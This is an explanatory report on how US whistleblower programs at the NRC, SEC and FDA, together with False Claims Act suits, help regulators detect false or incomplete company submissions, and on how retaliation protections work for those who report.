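# Whistleblower programs as a check on the evidence companies submit to regulators

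## Why a regulator that reads company evidence also needs insiders

A whistleblower program lets people with inside knowledge report wrongdoing or danger to a government agency. Most programs offer these people some protection, and a few offer money. In the United States, these programs operate alongside a much larger system in which companies that want to run a reactor, sell a drug or offer shares to the public do their own testing and counting, then send the results to a regulator. This evidence, such as a safety analysis, a trial dataset or a financial statement, is their submission.

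The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear plant, and on what terms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks for the patients who would take it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whether a company has disclosed what the rules require, and leaves investors to judge whether its shares are worth buying. Companies that train the most capable AI models are in a similar position to the firms these agencies oversee, because they run most of the safety tests on their own systems and write up the results themselves.

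### How much of the work the agencies repeat

A drug company tests its drug and sends the evidence to the FDA, where a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists reviews it. The agency's drug center "doesn't actually test drugs itself," according to FDA's public guide *Development & Approval Process*. The FDA can, however, inspect the sites where the testing happened. A large trial may run at hundreds of sites, each under a physician whom the FDA calls a clinical investigator. *Clinical Research* (2024), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, notes that no statute or regulation requires the FDA to inspect any of them. Reviewers rank the investigators in an application with a tool that scores 23 risk attributes, including enrollment, deaths and complaints, and then choose whom to visit, generally after the research is over. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring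 (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* reports that the agency classified 609 inspections of clinical investigators that year across all its product areas and judged that 15 of them called for official action. The figures can't show whether the rate is so low because most sites are honest and competent or because inspecting the files seldom reveals what someone has deliberately hidden.

Just under 300 SEC staff review the filings of more than 7,400 companies, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025). They must review each company at least once every three years, and they usually read the financial statements and related disclosures rather than the whole filing. The SEC warns in its *Filing Review Process* (2019) that a review does not guarantee complete and accurate disclosure.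 The staff's main tool is a letter asking the company about something that looks doubtful, and the company's written reply often settles the matter. So when the doubt concerns a fact inside the company, reviewers mostly rely on what the company tells them. Outside auditors do check the annual accounts, but the company hires and pays them.

The NRC does more checking of its own. It maintains computer codes for fuel behavior, coolant flow, neutron physics and severe accidents that its engineers can run to test an applicant's results. NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* lists such runs among the tools the agency "may use," which leaves them optional. Under NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), written for reviewers of new reactors, a branch chief should approve the need for a recalculation, and staff should redo only a sample of the applicant's analyses. They should also base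 their conclusions only on information that the applicant has placed on the docket, the official record of the case. In one of the job aid's methods, staff feed design parameters from the application into an independent code. This would catch a mistake in the applicant's arithmetic or modeling but not a false parameter, though the NRC does expect reviewers to understand the basis of the parameters before they start.

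The NRC also keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant and sends visiting teams. They too work by samples, and NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July 2026, directs them to inspect the minimum number of samples that each procedure specifies. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) put routine inspection at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site. The changes in NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, most of which the commissioners adopted in March 2026, cut those hours by 38 percent, which would leave roughly 1,250. The NRC staff justified the cut partly by the plants' record. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that could have led toward an accident has fallen by about 60 percent, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. This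 record is decent evidence that plants run better but weaker evidence about their paperwork, because a wrong analysis of an emergency cooling system causes no shutdown and isn't counted until somebody needs the system.

Inspectors who check only a sample of a company's work can miss problems, especially hidden ones, whereas ordinary carelessness tends to show up wherever they look. In about 2012 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, guessed that NRC inspectors looked at perhaps one plant task in 20, and reckoned that they missed 19 problems for each one they found. That estimate is too high because inspectors pick their samples by risk, not at random, but they can still miss a hidden flaw. In a hypothetical 200-site trial where one site invents its patients, the FDA would have a 2 percent chance of visiting that site if it picked four at random. Using risk scores should improve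 the odds, though a fabricator can make a site look ordinary. If a nurse names the site to the agency, the chance can rise close to certainty with a single visit.

### What a careful reader could find

Invented data is the crudest way to mislead a regulator, and the one a reader has some hope of catching from the submission alone. People who make up numbers tend to make them too regular or reuse them, and a statistician who looks for these patterns may notice them. Copies of real patients' records with small changes are much harder to detect this way. The proof is then in the original records at the site, which FDA inspectors compare with the submitted data when they visit.

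Omitted results are harder to detect, because a document can mislead without containing a false statement. Under NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information*, what a license holder gives the agency must be "complete and accurate in all material respects," so leaving out a bad result that matters breaks the rule just as a lie would. According to the NRC's guidance on audits, the information that staff rely on has to go on the docket, but other supporting records can stay with the company. Staff can read those records if they know there is something to ask for.

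Omitting results from drug trials can greatly increase the chance that a useless drug looks effective. The FDA generally expects results from two well-designed trials, so that its decision doesn't rest on chance or bias in one. If a useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of looking effective in any one trial, it has a 1-in-1,600 chance of looking effective in both. If the company can run ten trials and submit only the best two, the chance rises to about 1 in 40. Hiding trials this way is difficult in the United States because a company must notify the FDA before it starts trials of a new drug, although GAO noted that companies whose research is entirely abroad need not. It is easier to leave out patients or measurements within a trial.

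A test can also be real, and its results correctly copied, when its conditions differ from those the reader assumes. A careful reviewer can compare the conditions with the approved ones only if the document states them correctly and the analysis reaches the reviewer. The NRC uses the word "allegation" for a claim of impropriety or inadequacy whose validity has not yet been established. NRC's *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee* (1997) records that an allegation exposed a problem of this kind at the Maine Yankee plant in 1995, where the owner's agent had used an approved computer code outside the conditions of its approval.

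False certifications are even harder to detect from the document alone. A certificate is a statement that somebody did something, such as calibrating an instrument or following the protocol, and it looks the same whether or not they did it. Unless the date is impossible, the reader has to check whether the event happened. When FDA inspectors do that at trial sites, breaches of the commitments that investigators sign on a standard form are among their most common findings, though many of these are probably due to sloppiness rather than deceit.

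Finally, management may leave in an honest error that staff noticed. Suppose an engineer finds, after the filing, that a colleague used the wrong value. The manager thinks a correction would take months and probably wouldn't change the answer. A good reviewer may well find the error, but can't tell from the filing that the company already knew about it. The NRC requires license holders to notify it of important safety information, but only if the company itself has identified that information as significant. A manager can therefore avoid reporting the error by never quite reaching that conclusion, and the engineer may be the only person who can tell the agency what happened.

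### Who is in a position to know

A whistleblower is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger in an organization, usually from inside it, to someone able to act. A tip is an unchecked report from a whistleblower to an agency. An award is the whistleblower's share of the money the government collects because of the report. At the SEC, it is 10 to 30 percent in cases with more than $1 million in sanctions. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming a worker for reporting a concern. A protected disclosure is a report for which a law forbids retaliation. Protection depends on the kind of report and who receives it, so the same complaint may qualify when it goes to an agency but not to a newspaper.

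Lochbaum (2013), writing for UCS in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, argued that plant workers are best placed to detect safety problems early and that they normally go to their own managers first. That seems right, but different people around a company see quite different things. An employee may see the draft before the bad result was removed, the email in which a manager decided to leave an error alone, or the meeting where somebody chose which runs to report. But because large companies divide up work, an employee who knows that a number is wrong may not know whether it ever reached the regulator.

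Contractors see the raw work, often more closely than the company's own staff do. A drug company may hand its trial duties to a contract research organization, whose staff handle the patient records directly. They would know if a site had invented a patient visit, but usually not what the company later did with results from other contractors.

Outside analysts, such as academics, investors and advocacy groups, can use only public information. They can find numbers that don't fit together, and the SEC helps them by publishing its review letters and the companies' answers. This makes them useful for detecting invented data and contradictory accounts. They can do little about omissions unless the missing result left evidence elsewhere, and they can rarely show what management knew.

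The reports that reach the FDA partly follow this division. GAO found that the agency's drug center receives about 600 to 800 referrals a year about possible misconduct or noncompliance in clinical research, only some of them from whistleblowers. Most are reports that the ethics boards overseeing trials are required to make, and most concern the clinical investigators at the sites. Neither fact reveals much about the choices a company makes at headquarters when it assembles the submission.

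### Detection as a chain

Knowing about a flaw is a long way from getting it corrected. Five things have to happen. Someone must know of the flaw, that person must report it, an official who can understand the report must read it, the agency must be able to verify it, and the agency must act. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that the whole chain holds is their product. With numbers invented purely for illustration:

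0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.04

In this example, 80 percent of flaws are known to somebody, but the agency acts on only 4 percent. The table uses the same invented numbers to show what happens when a policy raises the probability of one link halfway to 100 percent and leaves the others unchanged.

| Link | Invented probability | Policies that work on it | New probability | Chance that the whole chain holds |
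|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows | 0.8 | Record-keeping duties; wider staff access to raw results | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| That person reports | 0.2 | Awards; protection from retaliation; confidential channels | 0.6 | 12% |
| The right official reads it | 0.5 | More intake staff; technical experts who sort tips | 0.75 | 6% |
| The agency can verify it | 0.5 | Inspection powers; rules on keeping original records | 0.75 | 6% |
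| The agency acts | 1 | Legal authority; budget; penalties | 1 | 4% |

Improving reporting helps most in this example because reporting starts lowest. The arithmetic doesn't prove that it starts lowest in practice, or that closing half the gap is equally hard at every link. But the product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if insiders report one flaw in five, even a perfect agency learns of at most one in five from them.

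The 0.2 is the chance that at least one of the people who know will report. If five people know and decide independently, each needs only about a 4.4 percent chance of reporting for the group to reach 0.2. Doubling each person's chance would raise the group's to about 37 percent. But real colleagues are unlikely to decide independently, because they fear the same manager and each may wait for another to report first.

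A policy that improves one step can also weaken another. An award that doubles reporting to 0.4 may bring in so many weak tips that the right official reads only a quarter of the good ones, which puts the chance of detection back at 4 percent. Anonymity may persuade more people to come forward, but investigators can't go back to an unknown source with questions. Lochbaum noted that the NRC prefers to know who its sources are for roughly that reason. If anonymity raised reporting from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowered verification from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance of detection would drop to 3.6 percent.

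Setting the last link at 1 is generous. Some of the 15 FDA inspectors GAO interviewed were frustrated that problems they found on site did not lead to more serious classifications. For a common type of study used to support generic drugs, the regulations then in force did not require basic steps such as following the study protocol, which limited the FDA's ability to cite serious deficiencies. Even if an insider reported such a lapse and an inspector confirmed it, the agency might have no rule to enforce, although its reviewers could leave the doubtful data out of their decision.

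The chain also leaves out deterrence. Some wrongdoing never happens because people expect someone to report it. If a company cared only about money, a 4 percent chance of detection would deter it from fraud only if the penalty were more than 25 times the gain. With a 12 percent chance, the penalty would need to be a little over eight times the gain.

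## How the three agencies take in reports and what they pay

The NRC writes back to almost everyone who reports a problem but pays none of them. The SEC pays some tipsters millions of dollars, but most get nothing. The FDA takes tips through several offices but has no award program, so a person who wants money for exposing a false drug submission usually has to sue the company on the government's behalf.

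### One allegation at the NRC

In the earlier example, an engineer's manager chose to leave a wrong value in a safety analysis that the company had already filed. NRC staff would handle the engineer's report under Management Directive 8.8. The current edition of these internal instructions is NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024).

The engineer can tell any NRC employee by phone, by email, on paper or in person, and a resident inspector at the plant is the obvious choice. The NRC sets no threshold for accepting a concern, and the concern doesn't have to involve a broken rule. But the NRC doesn't treat some matters as allegations, including problems the company has already logged in its corrective action program, where a plant records and ranks its own faults, unless the person can explain what is wrong with the company's response. The engineer could explain that the manager shelved the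 problem.

Staff accept nothing off the record. They take anonymous reports but try to get a name, partly so they can reply. If a caller won't give one, staff write down the number on the caller ID and ask whether they may call it if public safety requires it. This question may worry someone calling from a desk phone at the plant.

Whoever receives the report should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five days. The coordinator opens a file that staff can find only by its number, not by the whistleblower's name. Staff generally don't test the claim or mention it to the company until a review board has met, unless there is an "overriding safety issue," the NRC's term for a possible immediate or significant threat to public health, safety or security.

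The NRC tries to keep the engineer's name from the company. Inspectors who follow up on an allegation don't mention it in their reports, and the agency will neither confirm nor deny that a particular person has come forward. But it must explain the limits of this protection to the engineer early on. The NRC may release a name to deal with an overriding safety issue, obey a court, inform Congress, support an enforcement hearing or investigate deliberate wrongdoing. In a retaliation case it always gives the employer the name, because it can't investigate a firing without saying who was fired.

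The exception for wrongdoing matters most to the engineer. Anyone with the calculation can check whether the value is wrong, but finding out whether the manager knew depends on the people who were in the conversation. To find out, the NRC's Office of Investigations may release the engineer's name at its own discretion. Protection is therefore weakest for people who report facts that a reader of the submission could not discover.

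A person who is too frightened to talk on these terms can ask to become a confidential source under a written agreement. The NRC grants this status sparingly, mostly when it can't get the information otherwise. Staff may then drive to meetings in rental cars and send letters in plain envelopes with no government return address. The agreement has exceptions, and the NRC has to warn sources that the information itself may reveal who they are, as it could if only three people attended the meeting with the manager.

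### How the NRC decides what to do with it

An allegation review board normally meets within 30 days of the report. A senior manager chairs it, and the coordinator and at least one other responsible member of the office attend. When the report involves possible wrongdoing, an investigator and an agency lawyer should also attend. At about the same time, the NRC sends the engineer a letter restating the concerns so that the engineer can correct anything staff have misunderstood.

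According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, a typical allegation contains one to three separate concerns. The engineer's report contains two, that the value is wrong and that a manager knew and did nothing. The board can handle the two concerns differently.

For the wrong value, the board could order an inspection or a technical review by NRC staff, or it could ask the company to look into the matter and reply in writing. The NRC calls this last option a request for information, though people outside the agency often call it referring the allegation to the plant owner. The NRC uses "referral" mainly for matters it sends to other agencies. Its policy is to ask the company whenever that is possible and appropriate. The company is responsible for running the plant safely and has the staff, equipment and records at hand, so it can often settle a technical question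 faster than a visiting inspector can.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to this practice in a letter to the NRC about earlier guidance. It argued that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management, and that a worker who goes to the NRC has probably already raised the problem with the company or is afraid to. It also pointed out that the NRC can compel testimony and documents, which the company can't.

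Current policy deals with some of this. NRC staff generally don't send a request if it would expose the person who reported or endanger an investigation, or if the allegation is against senior managers or whoever would normally answer the request. Before sending a request, staff must make reasonable efforts to tell the person who reported. The company has to explain who did its review and how independent they were, and justify the number of people it interviewed or records it sampled. NRC staff should then verify part of the answer themselves.

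The verification can be thin, though, because one acceptable method is to confirm that a procedure or calculation the company cites exists and applies. That may be enough for a missing label on a valve. But if the allegation is that the company's evidence is misleading, the NRC would be checking it with more evidence from the same company. Since the engineer's report implicates a manager, the board would have good reason to send its own staff instead, and they should coordinate with the investigators first to avoid alerting anyone.

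The Office of Investigations handles the manager's conduct. The NRC defines wrongdoing as breaking a requirement deliberately or through careless disregard. Investigators spend up to 90 days on a preliminary evaluation, and they may stop if the alleged facts, even if true, would break no rule. The engineer's case could fail at this stage because the manager never identified the error as significant, so the company may have had no duty to report it. NRC staff are supposed to draft the violation they think occurred before an investigation begins, so they have to address this problem early. Investigators may also close a case for lack of resources.

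If they substantiate wrongdoing, they inform the Justice Department, which can prosecute. The NRC generally suspends its own enforcement while prosecutors have the case.

An allegation that arrives while the NRC is deciding whether to grant a license can delay the license but doesn't automatically stop it. Staff must judge whether they can still make the findings the law requires, considering how likely the allegation is to be true and how much it would matter. When possible, the licensing office should get an assessment of unresolved allegations at least 30 working days before the applicant expects to be ready.

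### The closing letter

The engineer may wait a long time. The NRC sends a status letter about every 180 days, and the board usually reconvenes after six months and then about every four months while a technical issue remains open. In the closing letter, the NRC explains what it did about each concern and what it concluded. If the agency is planning enforcement, the engineer normally has to wait until the NRC has told the company. For the most sensitive security concerns, the letter repeats the concern but gives no details of the evaluation or the conclusion.

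The NRC may find that the engineer was right about the value but that the error created no safety problem and broke no requirement. The letter would then acknowledge the correct facts and explain that the NRC did not substantiate an inadequacy. Staff can also close a concern because they had too little information to decide. A low substantiation rate therefore doesn't mean that the other reports were false.

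If the engineer thinks the NRC got it wrong, they can write back. The board then has to meet again, and the agency normally replies within 30 days. This is a useful check on the NRC's work, because the person who knows the most about the flaw can read the agency's reasoning and point out what it missed.

The engineer receives no award, regardless of what the NRC finds or how large the fine is. The directive allows payment only for travel to an interview, and a manager has to approve it.

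### The 2026 rewrite of NRC rules

In 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to overhaul its rules, structure and culture. According to a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the resulting work covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The allegation process seems to have survived so far. Directive 8.8 is an instruction to staff, so a new regulation doesn't change it directly, and in April 2026 the catalog in NRC's *Licensee Oversight Programs* still listed the January 2024 edition as active. The agency also continues to count new cases, and NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) includes figures through September.

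Changes around the allegation process may matter more. In July the agency revised the manual its staff use for enforcement after an investigation. NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) describes a new "graded approach" to enforcement panels, intended to make them more efficient. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) reports that the agency has also overhauled its Differing Views Program, which lets employees challenge the agency's decisions. That program is separate from allegations, but a reviewer who doubts a company's submission and is overruled by a supervisor may need it.

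Two proposed rules would amend parts of the federal code that contain the NRC's bans on retaliation. One is the reactor licensing package of July 2026, which Power Magazine describes as a single proposal with 17 measures, covering Part 50 and several other parts. The other concerns microreactors and would amend Parts 19, 30, 40, 50 and 70, according to HPS (2026), a society of radiation safety specialists. Amending a part need not change every section in it, so neither description is evidence that the bans themselves will change. The cut in routine inspection hours could affect reporting sooner, because a worker who would mention a worry to an inspector in a corridor may never phone one.

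### What the SEC pays for

Congress created the SEC's awards in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act. A whistleblower can earn an award by voluntarily giving the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions:

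- **Voluntary** means that the person came forward before the SEC or certain other authorities asked about the subject. An accountant who waits for an official inquiry and then files a tip about the same accounts is too late.
- **Original** information comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis. An outsider who works out from published accounts that the figures can't be right may therefore qualify.
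- **Led to** means that the tip contributed to the case. If enforcement staff never received it or didn't use it, the SEC denies the claim, even if the tip was correct.

The SEC adopted its main whistleblower rules in *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (Federal Register, 2011). The rules limit when directors, compliance staff and outside auditors can receive awards, because they might otherwise seek awards for reporting problems the company pays them to find. Many of them can still qualify if they report inside the company and then wait 120 days, or if they reasonably believe that the SEC must act to prevent substantial harm to investors. Ordinary employees don't have to report internally, but if they do and then go to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of their internal report, so they don't lose their place in line to a colleague who went straight to the agency.

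A whistleblower files through the SEC's online portal or sends in a form called a TCR, short for tip, complaint or referral. To remain anonymous and still be eligible for an award, a whistleblower must file through a lawyer, who checks the client's identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and submits the tip. The SEC learns the name only when it is ready to pay an award. Until then, investigators can send questions through the lawyer, which makes an anonymous source much easier to work with. Lawyers in this field usually work for a share of the award, so they have little reason to take a case that is unlikely to produce $1 million in sanctions. This may discourage weak tips, but it could also leave an employee with good evidence of a smaller fraud without a lawyer.

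Even when the SEC knows a whistleblower's name, the law forbids it to release information that could reasonably identify that person. The exceptions include evidence it must give a defendant in a public proceeding and information it shares with prosecutors or other regulators.

After a case ends with more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC posts a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim an award. The agency can permanently bar a person who files three or more frivolous claims.

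### How the SEC sets the share

The total award must be between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, however many whistleblowers share it. The SEC chooses the percentage under eCFR's *Amount of award*, but it may consider only the factors in Rule 21F-6, which eCFR's *Criteria for determining amount of award* lists.

Four factors can raise a whistleblower's share: how significant the information was, how much the person helped, how strongly the case serves the SEC's interest in enforcing the law, and whether the person used the company's own reporting system. Significance often counts most. Explaining a complicated transaction, naming witnesses or suffering unusual hardship may also increase the share. The enforcement interest can be stronger if the fraud is still harming investors, or if it took place partly abroad, where the SEC has trouble getting evidence. If an internal report prompts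 a company to confess and the company gets a lower penalty, the SEC may raise the whistleblower's percentage to make up for the smaller pool of money.

The share can fall if the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing, delayed reporting unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement in the misconduct and none for interference. Because awards are a percentage, an employee could earn more by letting a fraud grow before reporting it, and the rule against delay discourages this.

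Smaller cases follow a simpler rule. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if that would come to no more than $5 million. The presumption doesn't apply if any of the three reasons for lowering an award is present, though the SEC can sometimes excuse a delay. The agency can also set the presumption aside if the whistleblower gave only limited help or if a maximum award would be against the public interest. If the SEC collects $10 million, the presumed award is

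0.30 × $10 million = $3 million

and the largest collection the presumption can reach is

$5 million ÷ 0.30 ≈ $16.7 million

When the SEC collects just over $16.7 million, the whistleblower's award becomes less certain. On a $20 million collection, the award can be anything from $2 million to $6 million. A 20 percent share would be $4 million, $1 million less than the presumption would give on a $16.7 million collection. The minimum share of 10 percent guarantees $5 million only when the collection reaches $50 million. Between $16.7 million and $50 million, a whistleblower who exposes a larger fraud may therefore earn less than one who exposes a smaller fraud. The SEC can correct for this by raising an award because of its dollar size, but it may not lower one for that reason.

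All of these sums depend on what the SEC collects. If a court orders a company to pay $10 million and the SEC recovers $2 million before the company collapses, a 30 percent award is $600,000. In a case the SEC decided in September 2025, a whistleblower had helped staff understand complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and saved them a good deal of time. The SEC paid no award because it had not collected any money.

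As of August 6, 2026, the formula in Rule 21F-6 had not changed since the rule's September 2022 amendment.

The formula covers only violations of securities law, such as a false financial statement. A false reactor analysis or trial dataset counts only if the company also misled investors, for instance by announcing that a drug had worked when its managers knew the data were invented.

### Where a tip goes at the FDA

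The FDA divides its intake by product and by type of problem.

| What the person has seen | Where the tip goes | What the FDA can do |
|---|---|---|
| A contaminated, mislabeled or defective drug | MedWatch, the FDA's system for reporting side effects and product problems, or the drug center's quality staff | Inspect the factory, seek a recall, block imports |
| Invented data or unsafe conduct in a drug trial | The drug center's Office of Scientific Investigations; the centers for biologics and devices take complaints about their own trials | Inspect the site, leave out its data, disqualify the investigator |
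| A device company breaking the rules, for example by selling an unauthorized product | The device center's form for "allegations of regulatory misconduct" | Write to the company, inspect it, send a warning letter |
| A suspected crime, such as deliberate falsification or counterfeiting | The Office of Criminal Investigations | Interview witnesses, seek search warrants, take the case to federal prosecutors |

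This works well enough for a nurse who saw a doctor invent a patient. A statistician at headquarters who watched managers drop inconvenient measurements will find it harder to decide where to report. No single trial site is at fault, the pills aren't defective, and it may be unclear whether anyone committed a crime. The office for clinical trials is probably the best choice, and FDA staff can forward a tip that reaches the wrong office. But each transfer is another chance for the tip to reach someone who doesn't see why it matters.

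A credible tip can lead to a for-cause inspection, which starts from a specific suspicion. The inspector may arrive without notice and ask for particular patients' files. If the tipster says a site invented visits, the inspector can look for the appointment records, laboratory printouts and log of drug doses that real visits would have left. Fabricating all of these consistently is much harder than typing a false number into a database.

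At the end of the inspection, the inspector gives the site a written list of any objectionable conditions, and the agency later decides how serious they were. Reviewers can then repeat the main analysis without the site's data to see whether the drug still appears to work. If the FDA finds a pattern of untrue statements in a company's application, a 1991 policy lets it suspend its scientific review until the company shows that its data are reliable. If the drug is valuable, the delay can cost the company more than a fine would.

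The FDA is less able to find out what managers knew than the NRC and the SEC, which can issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony. The FDA has no general subpoena power, and its inspectors can examine records and ask questions but cannot make an executive answer under oath. Its criminal investigators can find out more by working with prosecutors, who can use a grand jury, though prosecutors take only cases they believe involve crimes.

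The FDA accepts anonymous tips, and when the public requests its law enforcement records, federal disclosure law allows it to withhold the names of confidential sources. It has no agency-wide equivalent of the NRC's review board and closing letter. A person who sends a tip may get an acknowledgment and then hear nothing, partly because the agency doesn't discuss open investigations. They may never find out if an inspector misunderstood the tip and looked in the wrong files.

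### Suing on the government's behalf

Rewards for exposing a false submission to the FDA come mainly through the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against cheating the federal government. The act lets a private person bring a qui tam suit, which means suing a company on the government's behalf and keeping part of what the government recovers.

The whistleblower files the complaint in federal court under seal, in practice through a lawyer, and gives the Justice Department the supporting evidence. The court keeps the case secret for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the department investigates. If the department then joins the case and it succeeds, the whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 percent if the case succeeds. The department can also ask the court to dismiss the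 suit, even over the whistleblower's objection.

Under the act, a company owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a fraud cost Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans, $10 million, the company would owe $30 million before penalties. The whistleblower would get $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government joined the case, or $7.5 million to $9 million if it didn't. The larger share compensates for a much riskier case, since the whistleblower's lawyers must then do the work and the department may have declined to join because it thought the case was weak.

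A false submission to the FDA doesn't fit this law easily, because the company is asking the agency for permission. It isn't asking for money, and in fact it usually pays the FDA a fee. The claims for payment come later, when pharmacies and hospitals bill public insurers for the approved drug. The whistleblower therefore has to connect several events:

1. The company knowingly gave the FDA false or misleading evidence.
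2. The FDA approved the drug, or left it on the market, because of that evidence.
3. Public insurers paid for the drug because the FDA had approved it.
4. The falsehood mattered enough that it could have changed the decision to pay.

The standard for False Claims Act cases became more demanding in 2016, when the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* that a misrepresentation must be material to the government's decision to pay. The Court added that if the government pays in full while knowing that a company broke a requirement, this is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material.

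Later that year, in *D'Agostino v. ev3*, a federal appeals court in Boston applied similar reasoning to the second link. A former salesman alleged that a device maker had misled the FDA to win approval. The court held that he couldn't base his claim on the approval having been obtained by fraud, because the FDA had known of the allegations for years without withdrawing it. But in 2017 an appeals court in San Francisco let *Campie v. Gilead* proceed. Two former employees alleged that the company had used an ingredient from an unapproved factory and given the FDA false test results. The court ruled for them partly because the FDA might have kept the drugs on the market for reasons unrelated to the alleged fraud. The Justice Department then told the Supreme Court that it would seek dismissal if the case went back to the trial court, in part because the lawsuit would burden the FDA with demands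 for documents and testimony.

The Boston decision reflects a sensible concern that a jury shouldn't lightly conclude that the FDA would have rejected a drug it continues to approve. But the FDA may leave a drug approved because it is slow, lacks proof or is unwilling to take the drug from patients who depend on it, even if the original evidence was dishonest. Under the stricter approach, a whistleblower's chance of payment can depend on whether the agency publicly reverses its own decision.

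Timing is another obstacle. A tip would do the most good before approval, when the FDA could still refuse the application, but public insurers have bought little or none of the drug by then, so there is usually nothing to recover. The main exception is government-funded research, where false data in a grant application or progress report can itself be a false claim.

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the Constitution does not allow Congress to give private whistleblowers the power to sue on the government's behalf, and the case was appealed.

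If the company's shares trade publicly, a tip to the SEC may be better, because the company could have deceived investors long before it sold anything to a public insurer. A whistleblower can't always collect both kinds of award. Under the SEC's rules in the eCFR, if another award program also covers a related case, the SEC can count that case only if its own maximum award would be no more than $5 million or the SEC's program is more directly connected to the case.

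### The programs compared

| | NRC | SEC | FDA | Qui tam suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intake** | Any employee takes a report in any form; no threshold | Online portal or TCR form | Separate channels for each product and type of problem | Sealed complaint in federal court, in practice through a lawyer |
| **Verification** | A review board chooses an inspection, questions to the company or an investigation; the agency can issue subpoenas | Enforcement staff decide whether to investigate; they can use subpoenas and sworn testimony | Inspectors can compare original records with the submission; no general subpoena power | The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join; a court hears any dispute |
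| **Payment** | None, apart from possible travel costs | 10% to 30% of money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million | None | Usually 15% to 25% of proceeds if the government joins, 25% to 30% if it doesn't |
| **Confidentiality** | Staff try to keep the name from the company, with exceptions for wrongdoing and retaliation cases; anonymous reports accepted | Anonymous through a lawyer until payment; the law limits disclosure | Anonymous tips accepted; the agency can withhold sources' names from public records | Secret under seal; the name usually becomes public when the court lifts it |

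## What protects people who report, and how often it works

If the manager in the earlier example learns that the engineer went to the NRC, the engineer depends on laws against retaliation. Those laws mostly help workers who have already lost their jobs, and who must file a claim and wait.

### Two remedies at a nuclear plant

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act prohibits employers from punishing nuclear workers for telling management about a suspected safety violation, refusing to take part in one, or going to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Workers who are punished can bring a claim under the section. It covers reactor owners, license applicants and their contractors, but doesn't protect workers who deliberately cause a violation without their employer's direction.

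The engineer would have 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation cases. Either side can then ask for a hearing before a department judge. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §5851*, if a year passes without a final decision and the worker isn't at fault for the delay, the worker can start again in federal court. A worker who wins can get the job back, plus lost pay, damages and legal costs.

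The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.7, bans the same kind of retaliation by the companies it licenses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule, or suspend or revoke its license, while the Labor Department handles reinstatement and pay. The current rule for companies that use radioactive materials divides these powers the same way (eCFR). The NRC's power comes from the license, so the NRC can punish the license holder but can't order it to pay a former employee. Any fine goes to the Treasury.

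According to GAO, the NRC can investigate after a worker complains to it directly or after it receives a copy of a complaint to the Labor Department. But a complaint to the NRC doesn't start a claim for compensation. An engineer who knows only about the NRC and waits for it to finish investigating could easily miss the 180-day deadline for filing with the Labor Department.

The two agencies can also disagree about the same case. *'Nobody Really Cares'*, an investigation by the Better Government Association, a Chicago watchdog group, describes the case of security worker Chris Mikusko. The Palisades plant in Michigan laid him off in 2013 after 28 years, and he said it was punishing him for reporting security problems. The Labor Department ordered the owner to give him his job back, and he later settled, but the NRC found his claim unsubstantiated.

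### Two laws for people who report financial fraud

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies from retaliation and, since a Supreme Court decision in 2014, employees of those companies' contractors. They must reasonably believe they are reporting certain kinds of fraud or a breach of SEC rules, but they don't have to be right. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. A worker who faces retaliation has 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, and can take the case to federal court if the department hasn't decided it within 180 days of filing.

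The Dodd-Frank Act added a more generous remedy in 2010. A worker can sue directly in federal court, usually has at least three years to do so, and can recover double back pay. An accountant who earned $150,000 a year and spent two years out of work would get $300,000 in back pay under Sarbanes-Oxley and $600,000 under Dodd-Frank, before interest.

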